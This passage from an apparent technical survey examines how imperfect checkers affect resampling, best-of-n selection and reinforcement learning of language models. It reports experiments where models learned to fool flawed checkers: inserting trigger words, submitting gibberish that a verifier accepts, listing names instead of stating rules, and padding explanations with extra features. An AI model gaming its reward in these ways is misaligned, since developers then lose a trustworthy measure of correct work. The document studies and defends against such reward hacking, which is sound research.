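When a checker gives scores, someone has to choose the threshold for acceptance. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. At the lowest threshold, the checker accepts everything, and the curve is at the top right corner. As the threshold rises, the curve moves down and to the left until it reaches the origin, where the checker accepts nothing.

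Raising the threshold uses more computing per answer, because each acceptance takes more tries. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of resampling on a given question depends only on p and the ROC curve, and that its limit as the threshold rises depends on the curve's slope at the origin. This slope, m, is the ratio of TPR to FPR among the very highest scores. The limit is m·p / (m·p + 1 − p), which is the resampling ceiling with m in place of TPR/FPR. With p = 0.1, a slope of 20 gives 69% and a slope of 200 gives 96%. If a threshold accepts some correct outputs and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100% after a finite number of tries on average.

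Small tests mostly measure how a checker behaves at loose thresholds, and two checkers that perform equally well there can differ greatly at strict ones. Suppose two checkers each accept 99% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones at a loose threshold. If 10% of a producer's outputs are correct (p = 0.1), 18% of the outputs either checker accepts will be correct, and it will take about two tries to get each accepted output. At a strict threshold, both checkers accept 10% of correct outputs, but one accepts 0.01% of wrong outputs and the other accepts 1%. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is then 99% for the first checker and 53% for the second. Someone who tests the second checker on 100 wrong outputs at the strict threshold has a 37% chance of seeing no false positives.

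Dorner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whatever accuracy one observes up to some budget, two checkers can both fit all the observations, yet one eventually reaches 100% and the other 0%. Even if the ROC curve is known to be concave, which rules out a decline, one usually can't tell from the observations whether accuracy will stay where it is or rise to 100%. In one of their experiments, a small Qwen model answered a school mathematics question and several larger models scored its answers. The choice of scorer hardly affected the results when there were up to three answers to choose from, but the results diverged when there were more.

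Iyengar shows that with n tries, false positives can reduce the success rate by at most n times the FPR, which helps explain why small trials look reassuring. In a trial with ten tries, an FPR of 0.1% lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point. But on a task that the producer solves one time in a thousand, the same FPR keeps the success rate from exceeding 50%, however many tries are made. Establishing such a low FPR also takes many labels. Finding no false positives among 1,000 wrong outputs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below about 0.3%.

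### Picking the highest score

In best-of-n selection, the producer makes n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without requiring a minimum score. Accuracy can rise with n and then fall, an effect known as overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that the loss in true performance grows as optimization against a learned reward model gets stronger.

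A small example shows how a good scorer can cause this. A producer's outputs are of three kinds:

| Kind of output | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 8 |
| Ordinary mistake | 69% | 3 |
| Mistake that fools the scorer | 1% | 10 |

This scorer is excellent by the usual measure, since it scores a random correct output above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time. Best-of-n picks a correct output if the n outputs include at least one correct one and none of the third kind. The probability of this is 0.99^n − 0.69^n, which is 30% for one output, peaks at 88% for ten, and falls to 37% for 100 and below 1% for 500.

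Dorner and colleagues proved that when outputs are simply right or wrong, best-of-n can decline in this way only if the ROC curve is not concave. A concave curve means, roughly, that a higher score always goes with better odds of being right. They also showed that with a concave curve, resampling until an output meets a threshold does at least as well as best-of-n for the same average number of tries. The example's curve isn't concave, because only mistakes get the highest score, but a threshold is still much safer there. Accepting the first output that scores at least 5 gives 97% accuracy at any budget, because the rare mistakes with the highest score then have no advantage over correct outputs.

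Iyengar also proved that, as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the top score. This share can vary widely between subjects. The answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak checkers, was correct 86–93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA. Selecting with a single call to one language-model judge did better on GPQA (46–49%).

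### Training against random errors

In resampling and best-of-n, the producer itself stays the same. Training changes it, so the distinction between random and systematic errors now matters.

Start with random errors. A correct output earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a wrong output earns it with probability FPR. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong outputs is

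J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the difference in the resulting "advantage" is J/σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this and works out how it drives training.

If a producer is right half the time and its checker has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, then J = 0.7, the checker accepts 55% of the outputs, and σ is about 0.5. Correct outputs get an average advantage of about +0.7 and wrong ones about −0.7. With a perfect checker these would be +1 and −1, so training at this point progresses about 70% as fast as it would with a perfect checker. As long as J is positive, the model predicts that accuracy rises steadily toward 100%, just as with a perfect checker but more slowly. If J is 0, the verdicts contain no information and accuracy doesn't systematically change. If J is negative,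 accuracy falls to 0. These predictions assume that the producer is sometimes right at the start and that there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, accuracy settles short of 0% or 100%.

J determines the direction of training, but the speed also depends on σ, which varies with the kind of error. Consider two checkers with J = 0.3. One rejects 70% of correct outputs and never accepts a wrong one, and the other accepts every correct output and 70% of wrong ones. For a producer with an accuracy of 13%, J/σ is about 1.6 with the first checker and 0.7 with the second, so false positives slow training more. Rad and colleagues saw slightly better results with the first checker when they planted such errors in a training run. The larger J/σ at the start seems to explain this better than the theory's late-stage convergence rates, which they connect it to. Under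 those rates, the second checker should do better, because the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them.

J matters for resampling as well. A theorem in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) implies that resampling until acceptance raises accuracy by p(1 − p)·J divided by the acceptance rate, so resampling helps exactly when J is positive. The size of the gain also depends on the acceptance rate, which can differ widely between two checkers with the same J. With p = 0.1, the accuracy ceiling is 100% for the checker that makes only false negatives and 14% for the one that makes only false positives.

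### When errors depend on the output

The analysis of J assumes that, at any given moment, every wrong output has the same chance of being accepted. Wrong outputs then always receive less reward on average than correct ones, so training cannot find anything better than a correct output. But with a deterministic checker, such as a test suite, some wrong outputs pass every time and receive as much reward as correct ones. The FPR is then the share of the producer's current wrong outputs that pass.

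If the earlier producer (p = 0.1) is trained against the earlier checker (TPR = 1, FPR = 0.05, so J = 0.95) and the checker's errors are random, training ends at 100% accuracy. If the errors are systematic, training can end at very different accuracies with the same rates. Dorner and colleagues considered training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the distribution that resampling produces, so in this case training would end at 69% accuracy.

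Without a penalty, the share of correct outputs can fall to 0%. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, correct approaches to a task compete with each other, and the one that is most probable at the start eventually takes all the probability. The equations depend on correctness only through reward, so a wrong approach that the checker always accepts competes on equal terms. Suppose that 10% of outputs are correct, split evenly among five methods, and that another 4.5% are accepted mistakes that all use one shortcut. Each correct method then has only 2%, so the shortcut is the most common rewarded approach and wins. Correct outputs become more common at first, as training weeds out the rejected ones, but then disappear as the shortcut takes over.

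The prediction fails here even if the error rates can drift over time. Rad and colleagues allow for that drift and argue that the current sign of J still gives the current direction of learning, but in this run J is always positive and accuracy ends at 0%. J stays positive because this checker has no false negatives, so J equals 1 − FPR, which is above zero as long as the checker rejects some mistakes.

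### The condition for reward to rise while correctness falls

The shortcut example treats each approach as a separate option with its own probability. In a neural network, all outputs share the same parameters, so reinforcing one kind of output can make others more or less likely. Moya and colleagues analysed this case for a fixed checker with no false negatives. They modelled training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

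Let a be the acceptance rate and h the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Then the rate of correct outputs is p = a(1 − h). Writing a′, h′ and p′ for the rates of change,

p′ = (1 − h)·a′ − a·h′.

The first term is the gain in correctness from more outputs passing, and the second is the loss from a larger share of them being wrong. Under gradient flow a can't fall. Moya and colleagues proved that training passes through an earlier and a later point with higher reward but lower correctness at the later one if and only if, at some moment,

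a·h′ > (1 − h)·a′.

Suppose 60% of outputs pass and a fifth of those are wrong (h = 20%), so that 48% of all outputs are correct. A 1-point rise in the acceptance rate adds about 0.8 percentage points of correctness, but a 2-point rise in h over the same period removes 1.2. The reward goes up while correctness falls by about 0.4 points.

Whether h grows depends on how the three groups of outputs are related in the network. Let C, E and R be the average directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely. Then h grows exactly when

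(E − C)·(C − R) + h·|E − C|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with h. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how often they occur, so they reinforce themselves more as they become more common. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that turns rejected outputs into correct ones, carried further, leads to accepted errors. For example, if rejected answers tend to be long, correct ones shorter and accepted errors shorter still, then learning to be brief favours the errors.

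When the first term is negative, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong shrinks if it is below a threshold and grows if it is above. If the first term is −0.3 and |E − C|² is 1, the threshold is 30%. The directions change during training, so the threshold moves too. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose along with reward when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start. Correctness rose and then fell when the initial share was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

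The condition can't serve as an alarm, because h depends on V*. Moya and colleagues proved that if the checker is the only source of feedback, the complete training record looks the same whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, however much data it has.

They also trained a small language model on a task with a deliberately flawed checker, which looked only at the last two digits of the answer, so the model could pass by copying a wrong hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the checker accepted and 40% outputs that it rejected. If the model matched that mix, J was about 0.57 before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the outputs passed and 2.2% were correct, and J was about 0.006, which is still positive.

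Labels from outside the checker can reverse this. In a second version of the run, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted outputs for correctness and added an update that pushed against the errors they found. They designed the update not to slow the growth in acceptance. Correctness reached 95.2%. Their proof that the method works assumes the audits cover all the accepted errors the producer makes. A quarter was probably enough here because copying the hint was the main way to cheat, so an update against the audited cases also worked against the rest. A producer with many unrelated ways to cheat would need more audits.

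## Experiments with planted errors and a known truth

Two checkers with the same error rates can produce very different training results, as the shortcut example showed. To find out what a particular error does, researchers need to know V* for every output a model produces during training. They can choose a task that has a perfect checker and add known errors to a copy of it. They then train the model on the flawed copy's verdicts and use the perfect checker to determine V* for each output.

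### Arithmetic with a damaged checker

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a short program can solve. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model answered 64 new sums four times each. Both models got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect checker.

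Some of the damaged checkers made random errors, accepting 20% or 50% of wrong answers or rejecting 20% or 50% of correct ones. Others produced systematic false negatives, rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting code or were in English. The rest produced systematic false positives, accepting either any number close enough to the right one or any output containing a certain word. The word-based error imitates a known weakness of language-model judges, which a single word can sometimes sway.

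Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes based on the way true accuracy changes during training. In ideal training, the checker makes almost no errors at any point. In delayed training, accuracy is at first lower than in ideal training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes to nearly zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

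| What the checker does | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
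| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false negatives mostly caused delays. The models stopped using the formatting code. When the checker rejected all answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language-detection program misidentify their language. A delay can still reduce accuracy if training has a fixed length. OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random.

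The systematic false positives in the table did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every output then got the same reward, so training had little left to reinforce.

The models trained with trigger words learned whole styles of answering. The model trained on "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly worked the sum correctly. The model trained on "python" wrote Python-like code and made up an output without running it. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. This collapse happened even though the checker's false positive rate was very low at the start, when few outputs contained the word.

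Training on the two words also affected Qwen's abilities differently. After training on "Certainly", Qwen solved 90% of the sums at least once in 16 tries, almost the same as after clean training (91%). It could still do the sums, but not reliably. After training on "python", it solved only 4% in 16 tries, compared with 86% before any training. Resampling with a perfect checker would therefore restore the first model's accuracy but not the second's.

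Egashira and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one trigger stalls training and another ruins it

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Let A*(y) be the score GRPO would give output y, relative to other answers to the same question, if the rewards came from the perfect checker. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is

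C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t.

Suppose half of the answers to every sum are correct, so a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1. If outputs containing a certain phrase are correct 60% of the time, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

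To test the idea, they sampled 10,240 outputs from the untrained model and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then did about 60 training runs, each with a checker that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
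| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage occurs alongside correct work. The model trained on "to the result" used the phrase whenever it added a number and could still reach the right answer. Such a phrase can spread even if it is rare at first, because training on correct answers also makes it more common. Once nearly every output contains it, the checker accepts everything and accuracy stops improving.

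When the conditional advantage is negative, the result depends heavily on the phrase's initial frequency. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was initially half as common and disappeared during training, leaving accuracy near that of a clean run. This resembles the competition described in the previous section, where the rewarded approach that is most common at the start wins. Correct work seems to displace a rare phrase that occurs with wrong answers before the phrase can spread.

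Gupta and Joshi instead say that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency, but these four runs don't fit that. The products for the two negative phrases are both close to zero (−0.008 and −0.017), yet those runs had the best and the worst results.

How reliably a trigger works also matters. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all, and training was close to ideal. This is probably because correct answers always pass, so once a model can solve most sums, solving them brings more reward than using a trigger that often fails.

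The same flaw can affect two producers differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that checker didn't harm it. But its accuracy collapsed under most of the numerical tolerances, which had only made the base models plateau. Egashira and colleagues suspect that this model could already get nearly correct answers, so rewarding close answers left it nothing to improve.

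### A narrower tolerance that does more harm

Another experiment halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, but not both. This checker made strictly fewer errors than the two-sided one on the same outputs, yet accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo.

Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's answers are usually off by 2 or 3 in either direction. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, answers centered on 100 nearly always pass, so training has no reason to shift them. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, answers centered on 100 fail about half the time, while answers centered on 105 nearly always pass. Training then moves the model's answers away from the right one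 because it is at the edge of the accepted range.

### Occasional access to the true checker

Developers may be able to use a perfect checker for part of training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the damaged checker and the perfect one. When they used the perfect checker at one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. In the "python" run, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the perfect checker at every second step.

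In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The damaged checker then accepted every output, so the models learned nothing from the training steps that used it, and accuracy improved only through the steps that used the perfect checker. A developer who later went back to the damaged checker alone would get no useful signal. The audits by Moya and colleagues, which directly targeted accepted errors, did make those errors rare.

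### Scoring the reasons for a decision

Many checkers have to grade work that is partly good, unlike an arithmetic answer, which is either right or wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task with a truth that a program can compute. A model has to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. Each situation has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out the decision in every case.

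The program can therefore also find the exact reasons for a decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. For example, if the rules block anyone who hasn't logged in from sending passwords, then a minimal sufficient reason for blocking an email is that the sender hasn't logged in and the email contains a password. A good explanation therefore leaves out the user's role.

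The true score combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features, of which three make up a complete minimal reason and five belong to none, its precision is 0.375, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.55.

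Arunkumar and colleagues damaged this score in seven ways. Before any training, they measured each damaged checker's selection error on a set of test explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with every feature. Selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, the checker scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker has a selection error of 0, and random guessing has 0.5.

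They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each checker for 150 steps and tested it on 96 situations under rules it hadn't trained on. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker | How it differs from the true score | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No difference | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
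| Sufficiency | Scores only how far the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Flips each feature between cited and not cited 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
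| Model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first run against the sufficiency checker, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the model learned to cite more features, increasing from about six to between seven and nine. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got a perfect score from the checker. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the extra features. The recall-only checker had the same weakness and produced the same behaviour.

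The outcome-only checker stopped providing a useful training signal almost immediately. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the outputs in the group got the same reward.

Noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency checker in these runs. Random errors had a mild effect in the arithmetic experiments, but the two results are consistent because the errors here aren't random in the same sense. Flipping 15% of the features corrupts about 80% of explanations, and the effect of a flip on the score depends on what the explanation cited.

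Three of the checkers did little or no harm. By the end of training, the outdated checker scored the model's explanations at least 0.3 too low, but it usually still ranked the better explanation higher. GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking, because it compares each output with others for the same task. The coarse checker was nearly as harmless, though one of its runs lost slightly more than the limit the researchers had set for harmlessness.

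The model judge scored explanations too high at the start of training, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit this. The low selection error suggested that it would not, and the run ended level with the exact checker. But this judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula computed the score from them. One run of this kind is weak evidence about judges that grade quality directly.

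### Predicting the damage before training

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final true score under the exact checker minus the final true score under the damaged one. They fitted the formula

damage ≈ β·s·u,

where s is selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the group's rewards differed, so that the model could learn something. The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers, whose scores are too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. It does less well for the outcome-only checker, giving 0.07 against an actual 0.16. And since they fitted it after seeing these runs, the real test was whether it held for new ones.

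They reran the experiment with different software, in eight configurations that included a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage was more than two standard errors above zero. But the damage was smaller than in the original experiment, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. For one run, the formula had predicted 0.311 and the result was 0.084. They tested several explanations for the gap, including the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision, and none accounted for it.

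The general pattern held up better. Optimistic checkers again did more damage for a given s·u, and the coarse and outdated checkers stayed close to harmless. But even the ordering wasn't fully stable. A second run with the outcome-only checker lost as much as the matching sufficiency run (0.094 and 0.093). The producer's skill also mattered. Under the sufficiency checker, Phi's damage rose from almost none (0.017) to 0.087 when it had more supervised training beforehand.

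Egashira and colleagues had concluded that developers can't use error rates measured before training to predict what a checker will do. Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as a solution, but for arithmetic it adds nothing to those rates. When outputs are either right or wrong and the checker only accepts or rejects, it ranks a pair wrongly if it rejects the correct output and accepts the wrong one, and it ties the pair if it gives both the same verdict. Selection error is the probability of a wrong ranking plus half the probability of a tie. This equals (FPR + FNR)/2, or (1 − J)/2, so selection error contains exactly the same information as J. The one-sided tolerance has a lower selection error than the two-sided one but does more harm.

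The audit of the explanation checkers worked better largely because the researchers had already thought of the exploit and included padded explanations in the test set. A test set of ordinary sums would hardly ever contain "python", so the damaged arithmetic checker would look nearly perfect on it. Conditional advantage has a similar limit, because researchers can't calculate it until someone suggests the trigger. Both methods can help a developer judge a suspected flaw, but they don't find flaws that nobody has thought of.

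Training settings can also change how much damage a checker's errors do. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication questions, with only 100 possible answers so that they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. Their checker accepted the same wrong answer on every question, plus a second wrong answer that varied by question. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared wrong answer and 90.9% after removing the others. When they tripled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The checker's reward stayed above 97% throughout, so it did not show the loss of accuracy.

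Li and colleagues attribute this to all the questions sharing one network. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one question, the update can make that answer more likely on other questions too, while updates from questions where the checker rejects it make it less likely. If the checker accepts the answer on every question, no updates counteract the increase. In a related test, they gave each question its own copy of the network, and the number of questions on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered. A count of the checker's errors doesn't capture this effect, and since the gap changed with the learning rate, no measurement of the checker alone could have predicted its size.

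### Updating the checker during a search

Another possible repair is to correct the checker as the producer finds its mistakes. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* with a search for short programs built from six operations, such as adding 1 or doubling. A program's true score was the share of eight test cases it got right. At each of 250 steps, the search tried 16 small changes to its current program and moved to the version the checker scored highest.

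The search reached a true score of 0.869 with a sound checker that ran the programs. With a simple statistical model trained to predict the score from a program's operations, the search got stuck within about 15 steps and ended at 0.178. A third version used the same statistical model, but every 25 steps Reddy and Karmakar ran the recently visited programs and retrained the model on the results. This raised the final true score to only 0.297.

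In a larger repeat, updating the checker didn't help this search method (0.207 with updates, 0.211 without). The search had apparently kept comparing new programs with an outdated score for its current program and stopped moving. When Reddy and Karmakar fixed this after the fact, updating helped again (0.282). Updating also helped against a search designed to move away from regions where the checker had just been corrected.

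They then used GRPO to train a small language model on Python problems, with one run for each checker. With a fixed learned checker, the true score peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 by the end of training. Retraining the checker on test results for 10% of the outputs gave a final true score of 0.397, not far below the 0.460 from running the tests on every output.

### From planted errors to natural ones

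Experiments with planted errors show what can happen when a producer is able to find a checker's flaw, but not how often real checkers have flaws that a producer can find. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that already appeared in at least 5% of outputs, and Li and colleagues had taught their network the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models exploited six of eight biases planted in language-model judges, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural errors of a real set of programming tests and found that wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training.

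Real checkers also have many flaws at once, and these can interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejects English with the one that accepts "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely, which neither flaw had caused alone.

The experiments also depend on having the right V*. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real security policies that they had kept out of training. The model trained on the sufficiency checker still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest average score of the six models (0.779). The differences between models were within the margin of error. The formula that had exposed the padding in the artificial task did not penalize it enough on real policies, and only the separate figures for precision and recall showed the problem.

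## Training runs against working checkers

Unlike researchers who plant an error in a checker, developers in an ordinary training run don't know what errors their checker has. They mostly have to rely on its accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. Several groups have tested how far that accuracy can be trusted by measuring it, training a model against the checker, and comparing the checker's verdicts during training with those of a better checker.

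### Mathematical answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o marked each answer against the answer key, and on a sample of 1,000 its marks closely matched those of human annotators.

Most training runs on such problems use fixed rules to compare the final answer with the key. Huang and colleagues tested three of these rule-based checkers. Each had a precision above 99%, meaning more than 99% of the answers it accepted were right. But their recall (another name for the TPR) averaged only 86%, and fell to 78% on a harder problem set. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

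Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker, in which a small language model rechecks every answer the rules reject, to recover the correct ones. A Qwen model trained by GRPO with this checker, using an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model for the rechecking, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. The hybrid's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout training, so the 2.3-point gain came without reward hacking.

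They then fine-tuned the small model on labelled verdicts, which made it a better checker by the usual measures. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But when they trained another model against this checker, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply and the trained model's benchmark accuracy collapsed. That model had learned to submit either a single character or a long stretch of gibberish.

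Genuine attempts at the problems, like those in the fixed dataset, rarely look like this, but in training GRPO strongly reinforces even a single success. If a group of eight answers to a hard problem contains seven genuine attempts that fail and one piece of gibberish that passes, the gibberish gets an advantage of about +2.6. A correct answer gets only +1 when half the group is correct.

Huang and colleagues also attacked a range of checkers directly, trying 13 kinds of worthless answer on each of 471 problems. The table shows three checkers that they also used in training. A generative checker writes out reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative one gives the verdict immediately. The attack column gives the lowest and highest success rates across six of the 13 kinds of answer.

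| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Attack success | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf, generative | 68% | 49% | 5–26% | No hacking |
| Fine-tuned, generative | 73% | 62% | 11–35% | Hacking after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B, discriminative | 90% | 78% | 0–1% | No hacking |

Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can steer the reasoning a generative checker writes out. Larger size protected checkers less reliably. The attacks fooled a general-purpose checker with 72 billion parameters 1.2% of the time on average, but fooled a math-specialized model of the same size 12.0% of the time.

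Accuracy on the fixed set did not predict these differences well. Another fine-tuned generative checker matched xVerify's precision and had a higher recall (86%), yet one kind of attack fooled it 28.5% of the time. Vulnerability to the attacks didn't fully predict what happened in training either, since the off-the-shelf checker was nearly as easy to fool as its fine-tuned version but wasn't exploited during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the checker's weaknesses, so a stronger model might find them. The evidence for discriminative checkers is limited because it comes from two sizes of one checker and a single training run.

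### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

Rule-based checkers can also have exploitable false positives if they test less than the task asks for. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that describe some trains and their cars, state which trains go east and which go west, and ask for a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker applies the submitted rule to the trains and tests whether every direction comes out right, rather than comparing the rule with an answer key. A model can therefore pass by submitting a list of the eastbound trains instead of a rule that explains the directions.

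Helff and colleagues added a second check that renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties the same, and applies the same submission again. A submission that states a real rule still works after the renaming, but one that only lists names fails.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never submitted anything that passed the first check and failed the second. The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which Helff and colleagues classify as RLVR-trained, did so regularly. There were 40 of these shortcuts on the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some submissions disguised the list as a rule, such as by defining an eastbound train as one that has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

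Testing the original checker on GPT-4o's submissions would have found no false positives of this kind. The comparison between model families doesn't establish that RLVR caused the shortcuts, because the families differ in many other ways. So Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model by the same procedure, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renaming check. In the copy trained with the original check, the scores from the two checks began to diverge partway through training (at about step 250, according to Gupta and Joshi) and kept diverging. In the copy trained with the renaming check, the difference stayed near zero.

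This repair takes little work, but it relies on the puzzles' designers knowing that the names can change without changing the right answer. Few tasks outside logic and mathematics come with such a guarantee.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A systematic flaw doesn't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used a popular set of short Python tasks. Each task came with about three tests, and another project later wrote about a hundred more for each. The experiment trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 400 steps, rewarding half of them for passing the original tests and half for passing the extra ones. Its author fixed two things in advance, the main comparison and the difference that would count as harm, which was 1.5 percentage points.

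The copies trained on the original tests received 8.4 points more reward. On unseen tasks, where the extra tests graded both groups, these copies scored only 0.2 points lower, and the analysis put the true difference below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the small difference doesn't mean that both had failed.

Here, measuring the checker before training gave a good estimate of its errors during training. About 15% of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. During training, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Sixteen sample programs per task were also enough to predict which tasks would have the most false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The samples didn't consistently predict whether these errors would harm the trained model. On unseen tasks with leaky tests,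 the Qwen copies trained on the original tests did slightly worse than the others, but in a second model family, the copies trained on the original tests did better.

The accepted wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. When correct and wrong programs in a group both pass, training does not favor the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups where something passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only mistakes there. But a mistake that passes on one task usually doesn't help a program pass the next. By contrast, the shared wrong answer in Li and colleagues' experiment and the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted passed on every question.

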